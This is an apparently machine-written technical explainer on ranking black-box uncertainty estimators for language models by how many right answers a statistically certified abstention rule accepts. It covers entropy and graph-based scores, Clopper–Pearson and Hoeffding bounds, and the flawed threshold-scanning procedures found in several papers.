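# Comparing uncertainty estimators for language models by how many answers they let a calibrated rule accept at low error rates

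## The task: from an uncertainty score to a certified error rate

In selective question answering, a system answers some questions and declines others. A language model writes an answer, a second procedure scores how doubtful the answer looks, and the system shows the answer only if the score is low enough. Users want to know how often the answers they see will be wrong. They also want to see plenty of right answers, since a system that declines every question makes no errors but is useless.

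An uncertainty estimator is the procedure that produces the uncertainty score, and researchers have proposed many. One way to rank them is to fix the share of wrong answers that users will tolerate and count how many right answers each estimator lets through. Often evaluators can get only text from the model, so they have to estimate uncertainty from repeated answers to the same question. This is called black-box sampling.

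The idea is older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) added a guarantee in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified almost 60% of ImageNet images and, with 99.9% confidence, left the correct label out of its top five guesses for at most 2% of the images it classified. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups applied the approach to language-model answers, including Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) in *Conformal Alignment*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) in *COIN*, and Dong and Shinnou (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*.

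### Notation

For each question the model produces a displayed answer, the single answer a user would see. The estimator gives the question and its displayed answer a score $U$, where lower means more trustworthy. A correctness checker (an exact string match, a similarity measure, another model, a person) compares the displayed answer with a reference and sets $E=1$ if it is wrong and $E=0$ if it is right. Once the system is running nobody knows $E$, so the acceptance rule can use only the score: show the displayed answer if $U \le t$, otherwise abstain. The threshold $t$ is the one thing left to choose, and two quantities depend on it:

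$$R(t) = P(E=1 \mid U \le t), \qquad \pi(t) = P(U \le t).$$

The accepted-answer error $R(t)$ is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, and $\pi(t)$ is the acceptance rate. The older literature on classifiers calls these selective risk and coverage. If $t$ is high enough that every answer passes, then $\pi(t)=1$ and $R(t)$ equals the base error rate, the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

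$R(t)$, the error rate among the answers the system releases, differs from the probability that it releases a wrong answer, which is $\pi(t)R(t)$. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that some abstention methods control only this second probability. A rule that answers one question in a hundred and gets it wrong every time keeps the second probability at 1%, but its $R(t)$ is 100%.

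The designer also sets two tolerances. The error level $\alpha$ is the highest share of wrong answers allowed among accepted answers. The failure probability $\delta$ limits the risk that the calibration set, the finite set of labelled questions used to choose the threshold, makes a bad threshold look good enough to certify. A procedure with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$ has at most a 5% chance of certifying a threshold whose true error exceeds 2%. If it cannot certify any threshold, the error level is infeasible and the system abstains on every question.

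*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers three ways to pose the problem: assign penalties to errors and abstentions and minimise the total, fix the acceptance rate and minimise the error, or fix the error and maximise the acceptance rate. Certified question answering uses the third. Geifman and El-Yaniv did too, arguing that meaningful penalties are often hard to set; their example was the penalty for an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

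### Ten questions

The table below lists ten displayed answers from an imaginary model. The score is the share of 100 extra sampled answers that disagree with the displayed one. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at that row's score, so that the rule accepts that row and every row above it.

| Question | Displayed answer | Score $U$ | Label | Observed error among accepted | Right answers accepted |
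|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Japan? | Tokyo | 0.01 | right | 0/1 = 0% | 1 of 7 |
| Chemical symbol for sodium? | Na | 0.02 | right | 0/2 = 0% | 2 of 7 |
| Sides of a heptagon? | 7 | 0.04 | right | 0/3 = 0% | 3 of 7 |
| Capital of Australia? | Sydney | 0.07 | wrong | 1/4 = 25% | 3 of 7 |
| Author of *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | 0.11 | right | 1/5 = 20% | 4 of 7 |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell? | 1989 | 0.15 | right | 1/6 = 17% | 5 of 7 |
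| Longest river in France? | Loire | 0.24 | right | 1/7 = 14% | 6 of 7 |
| Painter of *The Night Watch*? | Vermeer | 0.38 | wrong | 2/8 = 25% | 6 of 7 |
| Square root of 361? | 19 | 0.52 | right | 2/9 = 22% | 7 of 7 |
| Year of the Treaty of Tordesillas? | 1506 | 0.71 | wrong | 3/10 = 30% | 7 of 7 |

Raising the threshold lets the rule accept more answers, but the error rate generally rises, from zero among the three most trusted answers to the base rate of 30% when all answers are accepted. The rise is uneven. The observed error jumps to 25% when the rule accepts the wrong answer "Sydney", falls to 14% as it accepts more correct answers, then jumps again at the next mistake. Plotting error against acceptance rate for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, the usual way to show how well a score works.

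Suppose the limit on observed error is 10%. The highest threshold that meets it is 0.04, and the rule shows three of the seven right answers. If a different estimator gives the Sydney answer a score of 0.30 and leaves the other scores unchanged, six right answers come ahead of the first mistake, and the rule can show all six under the same limit. The number of right answers shown doubles, although the model, its answers and the base error rate are the same. This kind of error is also hard for black-box estimators to detect. A model that has wrongly learned that the capital is Sydney will write Sydney nearly every time, and as Terven and colleagues note, any method that looks for disagreement can miss consistent mistakes.

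Only the order in which the scores rank the answers matters here, so squaring every score in the table would leave the set of possible acceptance rules unchanged. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* that a score that assigns every answer the model's average accuracy matches the observed frequency of right answers perfectly but is useless for deciding which to withhold. They compare scores by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error over all acceptance rates. This is a sensible summary for someone with no particular operating point in mind, but much of the average may come from acceptance rates that someone who needs 2% error could never use.

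### Why the observed error is not a certificate

At $t = 0.04$ the observed error is zero, but the true error $R(0.04)$ could still be large. A rule that is wrong 30% of the time gets three answers in a row right with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%. More labelled questions make such a misleading result less likely, and the number needed depends on how strict $\alpha$ is.

Searching for a threshold makes the observed error even less reliable. If a score is unrelated to correctness and the model's base error rate is 30%, every threshold has a true error of 30%. Yet someone who labels ten answers, sorts them by this score and looks for any threshold with an observed error of 15% or less will find one about 74% of the time. Most of that chance comes from the top-ranked answer, which has a 70% chance of being correct and so giving an observed error of 0 out of 1.

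Adding a small safety margin may not be enough either. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, proposed taking the largest threshold at which the number of accepted errors, plus one, is at most $\alpha$ times the number of accepted answers. They aimed to hold the error at $\alpha$ on average over calibration sets, rather than with probability $1-\delta$. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact counterexample, with independent draws, in which the rule exceeds even this average target. The problem is the zigzag visible in the table. As the threshold rises, each additional right answer makes the condition slightly easier to meet and each wrong one makes it much harder, so the rule can switch between passing and failing several times. The largest threshold that passes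 may therefore do so partly by chance. A sound calibration procedure replaces the observed error with an upper confidence bound and accounts for the search over thresholds.

### What the certificate assumes

Calibration questions and future questions must be independent draws from one distribution, and the model, the prompt and the decoding settings must stay fixed. Each accepted answer is then wrong with the same probability $R(t)$, independently of the others, so the error count on labelled data can be used to estimate the future error rate. In *COIN*, Wang and colleagues prove this property from independent sampling. Dong and Shinnou state a weaker assumption, exchangeability (the joint distribution is the same whatever order the questions come in), but their proof also uses independent draws, so independence is the condition to check. The score may be computed from random samples, as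 long as the system draws fresh samples for every question in the same way.

Ordinary circumstances can break these conditions. A dataset with a dozen questions about each passage contains fewer independent draws than rows. A provider may update a model without changing its name. The questions may also change. Terven and colleagues trained a component to select answers and calibrated it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised the acceptance rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error among accepted answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. They then used the same calibration on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The component still beat the filter, but under their penalty for mistakes it scored below a system that never answers. Their calibration was an ordinary statistical fit without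 a certificate, but a certificate from TriviaQA would not have covered NQ-Open either.

Some choices must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the score and the order in which the procedure tries thresholds among these choices, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) adds the correctness rule. Priye and colleagues also warn that a rule can be safe on average but unsafe for one group of cases. For example, a rule certified at a 2% error rate over all questions can have a much higher error rate on medical questions.

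### Two meanings of power

Calibration can be read as a hypothesis test. In *Learn then Test* (2021), the null hypothesis for each threshold is that its true error exceeds $\alpha$, and rejecting the null certifies the threshold. The test's power is the chance that it certifies a safe threshold. Priye and colleagues call this certificate availability and compute it exactly. For a rule with a true error of 5%, a target of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, an 80% chance of a certificate requires 179 accepted calibration answers. The number required rises steeply as the true error approaches the target. With fifty groups that each need their own certificate, it is 450 accepted answers per group at a true error of 5%, and 13,407 at 9%.

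Papers on selective answering mostly use "power" to mean the share of right answers that the certified rule accepts, although the exact formulas differ. Gui and colleagues divide by the number of right answers, rather than just counting acceptances, because a selection method should not be penalized for accepting few answers from a model that seldom produces good ones.

The share of right answers accepted is a better measure for comparing estimators than the chance of a certificate, which stops distinguishing between them once certification is easy. Dong and Shinnou's experiments on TriviaQA, with one estimator, ten sampled answers per question and seven models, show how quickly this happens. At $\alpha = 0.10$, with an exact binomial bound, calibration found a certifiable threshold for every model in all 100 random splits of the data. All seven models therefore tie at 100% on the chance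 of a certificate, although their acceptance rates ranged from 52% to 99.9%. The share of right answers accepted also captures most of what the chance of a certificate measures, provided a failed certification counts as zero. On a single model with fixed displayed answers, the number of right answers is the same for every estimator, so any difference in the share accepted must come from the scores.

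### The order of work

A benchmark built on this yardstick goes through the following steps.

1. Fix the model, prompt, decoding settings, question set, correctness checker, error levels $\alpha$ and failure probability $\delta$.
2. Generate one displayed answer per question and label it right or wrong.
3. Sample the extra answers once, and compute every estimator's score from the same samples.
4. Split the labelled questions at random into a calibration set and a test set. *COIN* and Dong and Shinnou use equal halves. An estimator that needs training, like the predictor in *Conformal Alignment*, needs a separate third portion.
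5. For each estimator and each $\alpha$, run the same calibration procedure on the calibration set, and either keep the threshold it certifies or record the level as infeasible.
6. Apply the threshold to the test set and record the accepted-answer error, the acceptance rate and the power, with zero power where calibration certified nothing.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 over many random splits, then test whether the gap between two estimators is larger than the choice of questions and the randomness of the sampled answers could produce by themselves.

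## Computing the uncertainty scores from sampled answers

Nearly all black-box estimators start from a question, a displayed answer, and $k$ further answers that the model wrote to the same question. The displayed answer and the samples usually come from different decoding settings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) generated the displayed answer at temperature 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and drew ten samples at temperature 1. Wang and colleagues also drew ten samples in their *LEC* experiments, but they generated the displayed answer by beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and returns the most probable. Text interfaces seldom offer beam search, so an evaluator with only a text interface will usually have to generate the displayed answer at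 low temperature.

### Counting answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easy case. If a share $p_a$ of the $k$ samples picks option $a$, the uncertainty score is the entropy of those shares:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a .$$

It is zero when every sample picks the same option and grows as the samples spread out, up to $\ln k$ when all $k$ differ. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity answer instability and extends it to maths problems by extracting the final number from each response and treating 26 and 26.00 as the same answer.

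Free text needs one more step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would otherwise count as two answers. Farquhar and colleagues cluster the samples by meaning and compute the entropy of the cluster sizes, which they call discrete semantic entropy. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. Entailment is checked by a language model, either a small one trained for the task or a general one with a suitable prompt. The model is given the question along with both answers, because "Paris" alone doesn't state a claim. The procedure takes the samples in order, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and adds it to the first cluster where entailment holds in both directions. If there is no such cluster, the sample starts a new one. If cluster $c$ contains a share $p_c$ of the samples, the score is $-\sum_c p_c \ln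 p_c$.

The clusters depend on details that a benchmark has to fix in advance. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) merges two answers when the entailment probability exceeds 0.5 in both directions. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use a weaker condition, merging them when entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. The order of the answers can also matter, because entailment judgements are not always transitive. Suppose answer B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. All three share a cluster if B comes first, but C gets its own if A comes first. Entailment judgements can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where "1998" and "1 October 1998" went into separate clusters, so the model looked uncertain about a date on which its answers agreed.

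*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) lists two cruder summaries of the same clusters: the number of clusters and the share of samples outside the largest one. Some authors divide the entropy by $\ln k$ to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. At a fixed $k$, this doesn't change the order of the questions, so it doesn't affect power.

### Scores from pairwise similarities

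Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers means the same thing. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, where "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor entirely different ones. Their scores use the degree of similarity instead. For samples $i$ and $j$, let $w_{ij}$ be a similarity between 0 and 1, averaged over the two directions, with $w_{ii}=1$. The samples are the nodes of a graph, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$.

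**Deg** is the average dissimilarity over all ordered pairs, each sample's pair with itself included:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1-\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}.$$

**EigV** is a graded count of the clusters. Let $W$ be the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ of the normalised graph Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$. Then

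$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\,1-\lambda_i).$$

The Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for every group of samples with no links to the rest, and each zero eigenvalue adds 1 to the sum. A weak link between two groups raises one of these eigenvalues slightly, so the sum falls below the number of groups.

**Ecc**, short for eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of $L$ whose eigenvalues fall below a cutoff. Their entries for sample $j$ form a vector $v_j$, and similar samples have vectors that are close together. The score is $U_{\text{Ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_j \lVert v_j-\bar v\rVert^2}$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the vectors.

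The choice of similarity measure seems to matter more than the choice among these formulas. Lin and colleagues tried word overlap, the probability that one answer entails the other, and the probability that the two do not contradict each other. They evaluated each score by the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of them. With the model LLaMA on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, Deg reached 0.373 using non-contradiction and 0.411 using entailment, while the three entailment-based scores all reached between 0.404 and 0.411. One of their examples shows why. Asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model produced "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and eight other answers, most of them poor. Few of these contradict each other, so an uncertainty score based on contradiction was low.

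### Five samples by hand

If four of five sampled answers name the Loire as the longest river in France and one names the Rhône, the entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.50$. For Deg with yes-or-no similarity, the four Loire answers form $4\times4=16$ matching ordered pairs and the Rhône answer matches itself. The other 8 of the 25 pairs don't match, so the score is $8/25 = 0.32$. EigV is 2 because the answers form two unlinked groups. With a 3–2 split, the entropy rises to 0.67 and Deg to $12/25=0.48$, but EigV is still 2.

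Five answers can split in only seven ways, and with yes-or-no similarity the split determines every score:

| Split | Entropy | Deg | EigV | Ecc | Share outside largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.4 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.6 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 4 | 1.73 | 0.6 |
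| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.8 |

With five samples and yes-or-no similarity, entropy and Deg rank the seven possible splits in the same order. They are therefore equivalent in a power comparison, and any reported difference between them is a bug. With ten samples, they can rank splits differently. For example, a 6–1–1–1–1 split has a lower Deg than a 4–4–2 split (0.60 against 0.64) but a higher entropy (1.23 against 1.05). EigV and Ecc depend only on the number of clusters here, so they give a 4–1 split the same score as a 3–2 split.

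A thousand questions scored this way have at most seven distinct scores, and the threshold has to accept or reject all questions with the same score together. Arana and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They ran four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 50 grade-school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They drew five samples at temperature 0.7 and displayed the majority answer. All five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 prompt–model pairs, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. Of the other 99 answers, 61 (61.6%) were wrong.

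Disagreement is a strong warning sign, but on these data the score is useless at strict error levels. Even the lowest threshold accepts all 421 unanimous answers, with an observed error of 9.5%, so under a 5% limit the rule can accept nothing. With five samples, no score lies between 0 and 0.5004, so all thresholds up to 0.5 accept the same answers. This explains why Arana and colleagues found constant accuracy and acceptance rate over that range, which they instead read as a sign that the rule is insensitive to the choice of threshold. At 0.6, the rule also accepts the 69 answers with 4–1 splits, and accuracy drops from 90.5% to 84.2%, which implies that roughly 37 of those 69 were wrong.

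Ties can also distort summary measures. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared five confidence scores for Qwen3-32B by the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate. The frequency of the predicted class among four samples ranked first (0.808) when they joined the curve's points with straight lines, but last (0.683) when they drew the curve in steps to include only thresholds that exist.

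Graded similarities break up most of the blocks of tied scores. Suppose the entailment model gives a Loire answer and a Rhône answer a similarity of 0.05 instead of 0, and still gives answers that name the same river a similarity of 1. EigV, which was 2 for both splits, becomes 1.82 for the 4–1 split and 1.90 for the 3–2 split. Two 4–1 splits can also get different scores. If the fifth answer's similarity to the other four is 0.4 instead of 0.05, Deg falls from 0.30 to 0.19 and EigV from 1.82 to 1.29.

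The unanimous block matters most at strict error levels, but graded similarity helps less there. Five paraphrases with pairwise similarities of 0.97 get a Deg of 0.024, which ranks them as more uncertain than five answers with similarities of 0.99. Some of that gap may reflect real uncertainty, but some of it comes from wording and quirks of the entailment model. If all five samples are the same string, the score depends on the implementation. Setting the similarity of identical strings to 1 keeps such questions tied, while running the entailment model on them produces tiny differences that have little to do with whether the answer is right. The additional thresholds help only if the finer order is related to correctness, which the evaluator has to check on the data.

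### Rating the question or rating the displayed answer

Entropy, EigV and the question-level versions of Deg and Ecc above are functions of the samples alone. They rate the question, and they would give the same number whatever answer the system displayed. Lin and colleagues keep this kind of score apart from one that rates a particular answer. The simplest answer-level score is the average disagreement between the displayed answer $\hat y$ and the samples $s_1,\dots,s_k$:

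$$U_{\text{agree}} = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a(\hat y, s_j).$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) gives several choices for $a$. With exact match, $a$ is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The scores in the previous section's ten-question table use exact match. A more lenient choice is an entailment model's probability that the two answers do not contradict each other. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) also includes the probability of entailment. Deg has an answer-level version of the same form, the average similarity of one sample to all the samples.

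The two kinds of score can rate the same answer in opposite ways. Suppose the system displays "the Rhône" and all five samples answer the Loire. The entropy is 0, Deg is 0 and EigV is 1, the lowest value each can take, so a question-level score ranks this wrong answer among the most trusted in the dataset. The disagreement score, however, is 1, its highest possible value. This can happen with an ordinary model because low-temperature decoding tends to find the most probable wording, and "Rhône" may be the most probable single string even though the various ways of naming the Loire are together far more probable.

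Adding the displayed answer to the pool before clustering, as Bouchard and Chauhan do for semantic entropy, only partly solves the problem. The six answers now split 5–1, and the entropy rises to 0.45. But the split and the entropy are the same when the displayed answer is "Loire" and four of the five samples agree with it, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer differs from the rest.

How much answer-level scores improve on question-level ones depends on the model. Lin and colleagues drew 20 samples per question, judged each one, and reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On TriviaQA with LLaMA, question-level EigV reached 0.865 and answer-level Deg reached 0.946. With LLaMA 2 the figures were 0.892 and 0.894, and with GPT-3.5 the answer-level score was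 slightly worse, at 0.805 against 0.818. The gain will probably be smaller than LLaMA's in a benchmark that displays one low-temperature answer, because that answer usually belongs to the majority, whereas Lin and colleagues also judged the samples outside it. If the system displays the majority answer by design, as Arana and colleagues did, exact-match disagreement equals the share of samples outside the largest cluster, so the question-level and answer-level versions of that score are the same.

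### Asking the model

The baseline that needs the least compute is to ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 100 along with its answer, and to accept the answers with the highest numbers. The quality of these numbers varies widely. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. When the model answered nearly everything, 53% of its answers were wrong. Among the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence, the error was 32%, still far above a 2% limit. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports stated confidence at the top of the scale on 97.7% of the questions and an AUROC of 0.554. It also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples, but this score appears to be the number of correct samples. Computing it requires the reference answers, so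 the result does not show what a black-box score could achieve.

Stated confidence also produces large groups of tied answers. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available threshold, which reached 98%, rejected 39.7%. When they replaced the stated digits with an average weighted by the model's token probabilities, rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%. An evaluator who sees only text lacks those probabilities, but can instead average the stated confidence over several samples. In their tests, this reduced the share of answers covered by the five most common values from 92% to 45%, and took about four times as much computation.

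The comparison should still include the model's stated confidence as a baseline. Over four classification datasets, the stated confidence of Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.661, against 0.573 for the frequency of the predicted class among four samples. Stated confidence takes only one extra line of output, so a sampling-based score that can't beat it isn't worth the extra computation.

### Sampled answers against token probabilities

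Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested how much an evaluator loses by seeing only the model's text. For six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and four multiple-choice datasets, they computed the entropy both from the probabilities given by the model's logits and from the answer frequencies in 20 samples at temperature 1.

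| Average AUROC over six models | From logits | From sample frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| MedMCQA | 0.618 | 0.626 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| MedQA | 0.599 | 0.598 |

In their results section, Yang and Liu describe frequencies and logits as "essentially equivalent", which fits the numbers better than their abstract's claim of a win for frequencies. This is expected because the answers were a single token long, and at temperature 1 the sample frequencies estimate the same probabilities that the logits give. The small advantage for frequencies may come from the labelling. Yang and Liu marked the most frequent answer among the 20 samples as right or wrong, and how close the vote was among those samples carries some information about whether that answer won by chance.

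The evidence for free text supports the same conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy performs about as well as the version that weights each sample by its probability. The weighted version had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy of token probabilities that ignores meaning. In Lin and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, the weighted version reached only 0.766 with LLaMA, compared with 0.946 for answer-level Deg, partly because it scores questions while Deg scores individual answers. With LLaMA 2, it reached 0.898, about level with the best black-box scores (0.894 for Deg).

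Arana and colleagues add less to this than their abstract suggests. They report that answer instability is competitive with semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.799 for both on Claude Sonnet, 0.750 for both on Claude Haiku, 0.793 against 0.766 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.643 against 0.609 on GPT-4o. But their version of semantic entropy clusters the extracted answers by exact match, which they acknowledge makes the two functionally equivalent, so the experiment doesn't show whether entailment clustering is worth the extra computation on free text. Their best result by task was 0.963 on the constraint instructions, compared with 0.656 on multiple choice and 0.680 on maths. That result relies on a parser that records whether each response satisfied the constraint, and a system that can run this check on its samples can run it on the displayed answer instead of computing an uncertainty score.

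Access to the model's internals probably helps detect wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* points out that a model may give a low probability to the words of an answer even when all its samples repeat it, so token probabilities could in principle flag an error that leaves semantic entropy at zero. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for five-sample semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. At strict error levels, these consistent mistakes may make up most of the errors remaining among the accepted answers.

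### What the scores cost

Each question needs $k$ sampled answers in addition to the displayed one. Comparing every pair of samples in both directions takes $k(k-1)$ entailment checks, which is 90 for ten samples and 380 for twenty. Farquhar and colleagues' clustering needs fewer checks when the samples agree, because it compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster. If all the samples mean the same thing, it takes $2(k-1)$ checks, which is 18 for ten samples. Comparing each sample with the displayed answer in both directions takes $2k$ checks. Exact-match scores and the entropy of multiple-choice answers need no entailment model.

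Generating the answers usually takes longer than checking them for entailment. On Lin and colleagues' hardware, a 13-billion-parameter model took between 2 and 11 seconds to generate 20 answers per question, and a small entailment model took about 0.8 seconds to run the 380 checks. The checks can cost more than generation if a commercial model runs them, as GPT-3.5 did for Farquhar and colleagues, because a benchmark of 2,000 questions with ten samples each could require up to 180,000 paid checks on top of 20,000 samples.

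Once the answers have been sampled, adding more estimators takes little extra computation. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes both semantic entropy and the graph-based scores from one matrix of entailment probabilities between 20 samples. Some estimators also need labelled data for tuning. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 labelled questions to tune the sharpness of the entailment probabilities and the eigenvalue cutoff for Ecc. Such tuning counts as training, so it needs its own third portion of the data, and every estimator in the comparison should have the same opportunity to be tuned.

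## Turning a score into a certified acceptance rule

An uncertainty score ranks the answers, and calibration determines how far down the ranking the system may accept them. For a single threshold chosen in advance, this takes one formula. It is harder when the threshold is chosen on the same labels used to certify it, and several published procedures get that step wrong.

### Bounding the error at one threshold

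Suppose a threshold $t$, fixed before anyone saw the labels, accepts $m$ calibration answers, of which $w$ are wrong. Although $m$ is random, Dong and Shinnou show that for any given $m$, $w$ follows a binomial distribution with $m$ trials and error probability $R(t)$.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest error rate that a count of $w$ leaves plausible. It is the value $U$ at which $w$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

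$$\sum_{i=0}^{w}\binom{m}{i}U^i(1-U)^{m-i}=\delta .$$

At any error rate above $U$, so few errors would be even less likely. The bound fails only if the true rate $R(t)$ is above $U$, which therefore requires an error count so low that, under the true rate, the probability of that count or a lower one is below $\delta$. A calibration set produces such a count with probability less than $\delta$.

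$U$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $w+1$ and $m-w$, which is `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(1-delta, w+1, m-w)` in Python. If every accepted answer is wrong, $U$ is 1. Many statistics packages return a two-sided interval by default, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval corresponds to $\delta = 0.025$, which is stricter than the intended 0.05.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound in closed form. The probability that the observed error rate $w/m$ falls short of $R(t)$ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

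$$U_H = \frac{w}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound $U$ never exceeds $U_H$. If the true error rate were $U_H$, then $w$ or fewer errors would put the observed rate at least $\varepsilon$ below the true one, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. The probability of $w$ or fewer errors falls as the true error rate rises, so the rate at which it equals $\delta$, which is $U$, is at most $U_H$.

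The gap is easiest to see when the accepted answers contain no errors. The Clopper–Pearson equation then reduces to $(1-U)^m=\delta$, so certifying an error level $\alpha$ takes at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\alpha)$ accepted answers. Hoeffding's bound takes $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$. At $\delta=0.05$ the minimum counts are:

| Error level $\alpha$ | Clopper–Pearson, no errors | Clopper–Pearson, one error | Hoeffding, no errors |
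|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 236 | 3,745 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |

Halving the error level roughly doubles the Clopper–Pearson count and quadruples Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it must allow for a variance of up to 0.25, while the variance of a right-or-wrong label at a 2% error rate is about 0.02. A benchmark has no reason to use Hoeffding's bound. Wang and colleagues' *COIN* offers it as the faster one to compute, but the beta quantile for Clopper–Pearson takes negligible time compared with sampling ten answers from a language model.

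Wang and colleagues report that on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, Hoeffding's bound gave Vicuna-13B a power of 0.92 at $\alpha=0.25$, 0.13 more than Clopper–Pearson did. The bounds alone cannot produce this difference, because Clopper–Pearson certifies every threshold that Hoeffding's bound certifies. It probably comes from the paper's scoring, which sets power to zero in any trial where the test error exceeds $\alpha$.

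### Why scanning the thresholds breaks the guarantee

Both bounds hold for a threshold chosen without looking at the labels. They are not guaranteed to hold if we compute the bound at every score in the calibration set, each time with the same $\delta$, and keep the largest threshold that passes, because each threshold has a separate chance of passing by luck.

If a score is unrelated to correctness and the model's true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold, certifying any threshold at $\alpha=0.05$ is a mistake. The scan makes this mistake if the 59 most trusted answers contain no errors, which happens 4.8% of the time, or if the top 93 contain at most one error, which happens 5.0% of the time. Both happen in only 2.4% of calibration sets, so these two checks already wrongly certify a threshold about 7.5% of the time. Three more checks (at most 2 errors in the top 124, 3 in 153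 or 4 in 181) bring the total to about 12%, and it keeps growing as the calibration set gets larger.

This scan is common in the literature. In the appendix of *LEC*, Wang and colleagues use it for their Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding baselines. Their loop goes through the sorted scores and overwrites the stored threshold whenever one passes the test, so it returns the last threshold that passes, even if earlier ones failed. Dong and Shinnou prove a guarantee for a preset list of $K$ thresholds, each tested at $\delta/K$, but their pseudocode runs the same scan at the full $\delta$. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, a valid method that stops at the first failure, but their loop continues past failures.

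One of their results may show a failure. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at $\alpha=0.05$, the scan certified a threshold in 14 of 100 random splits, and the test error in those 14 averaged 5.5%, above the 5% target. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the calibration and test halves come from one fixed pool of questions. When the calibration half happens to get few of the errors, the test half gets more, which inflates the test error in the splits that pass.

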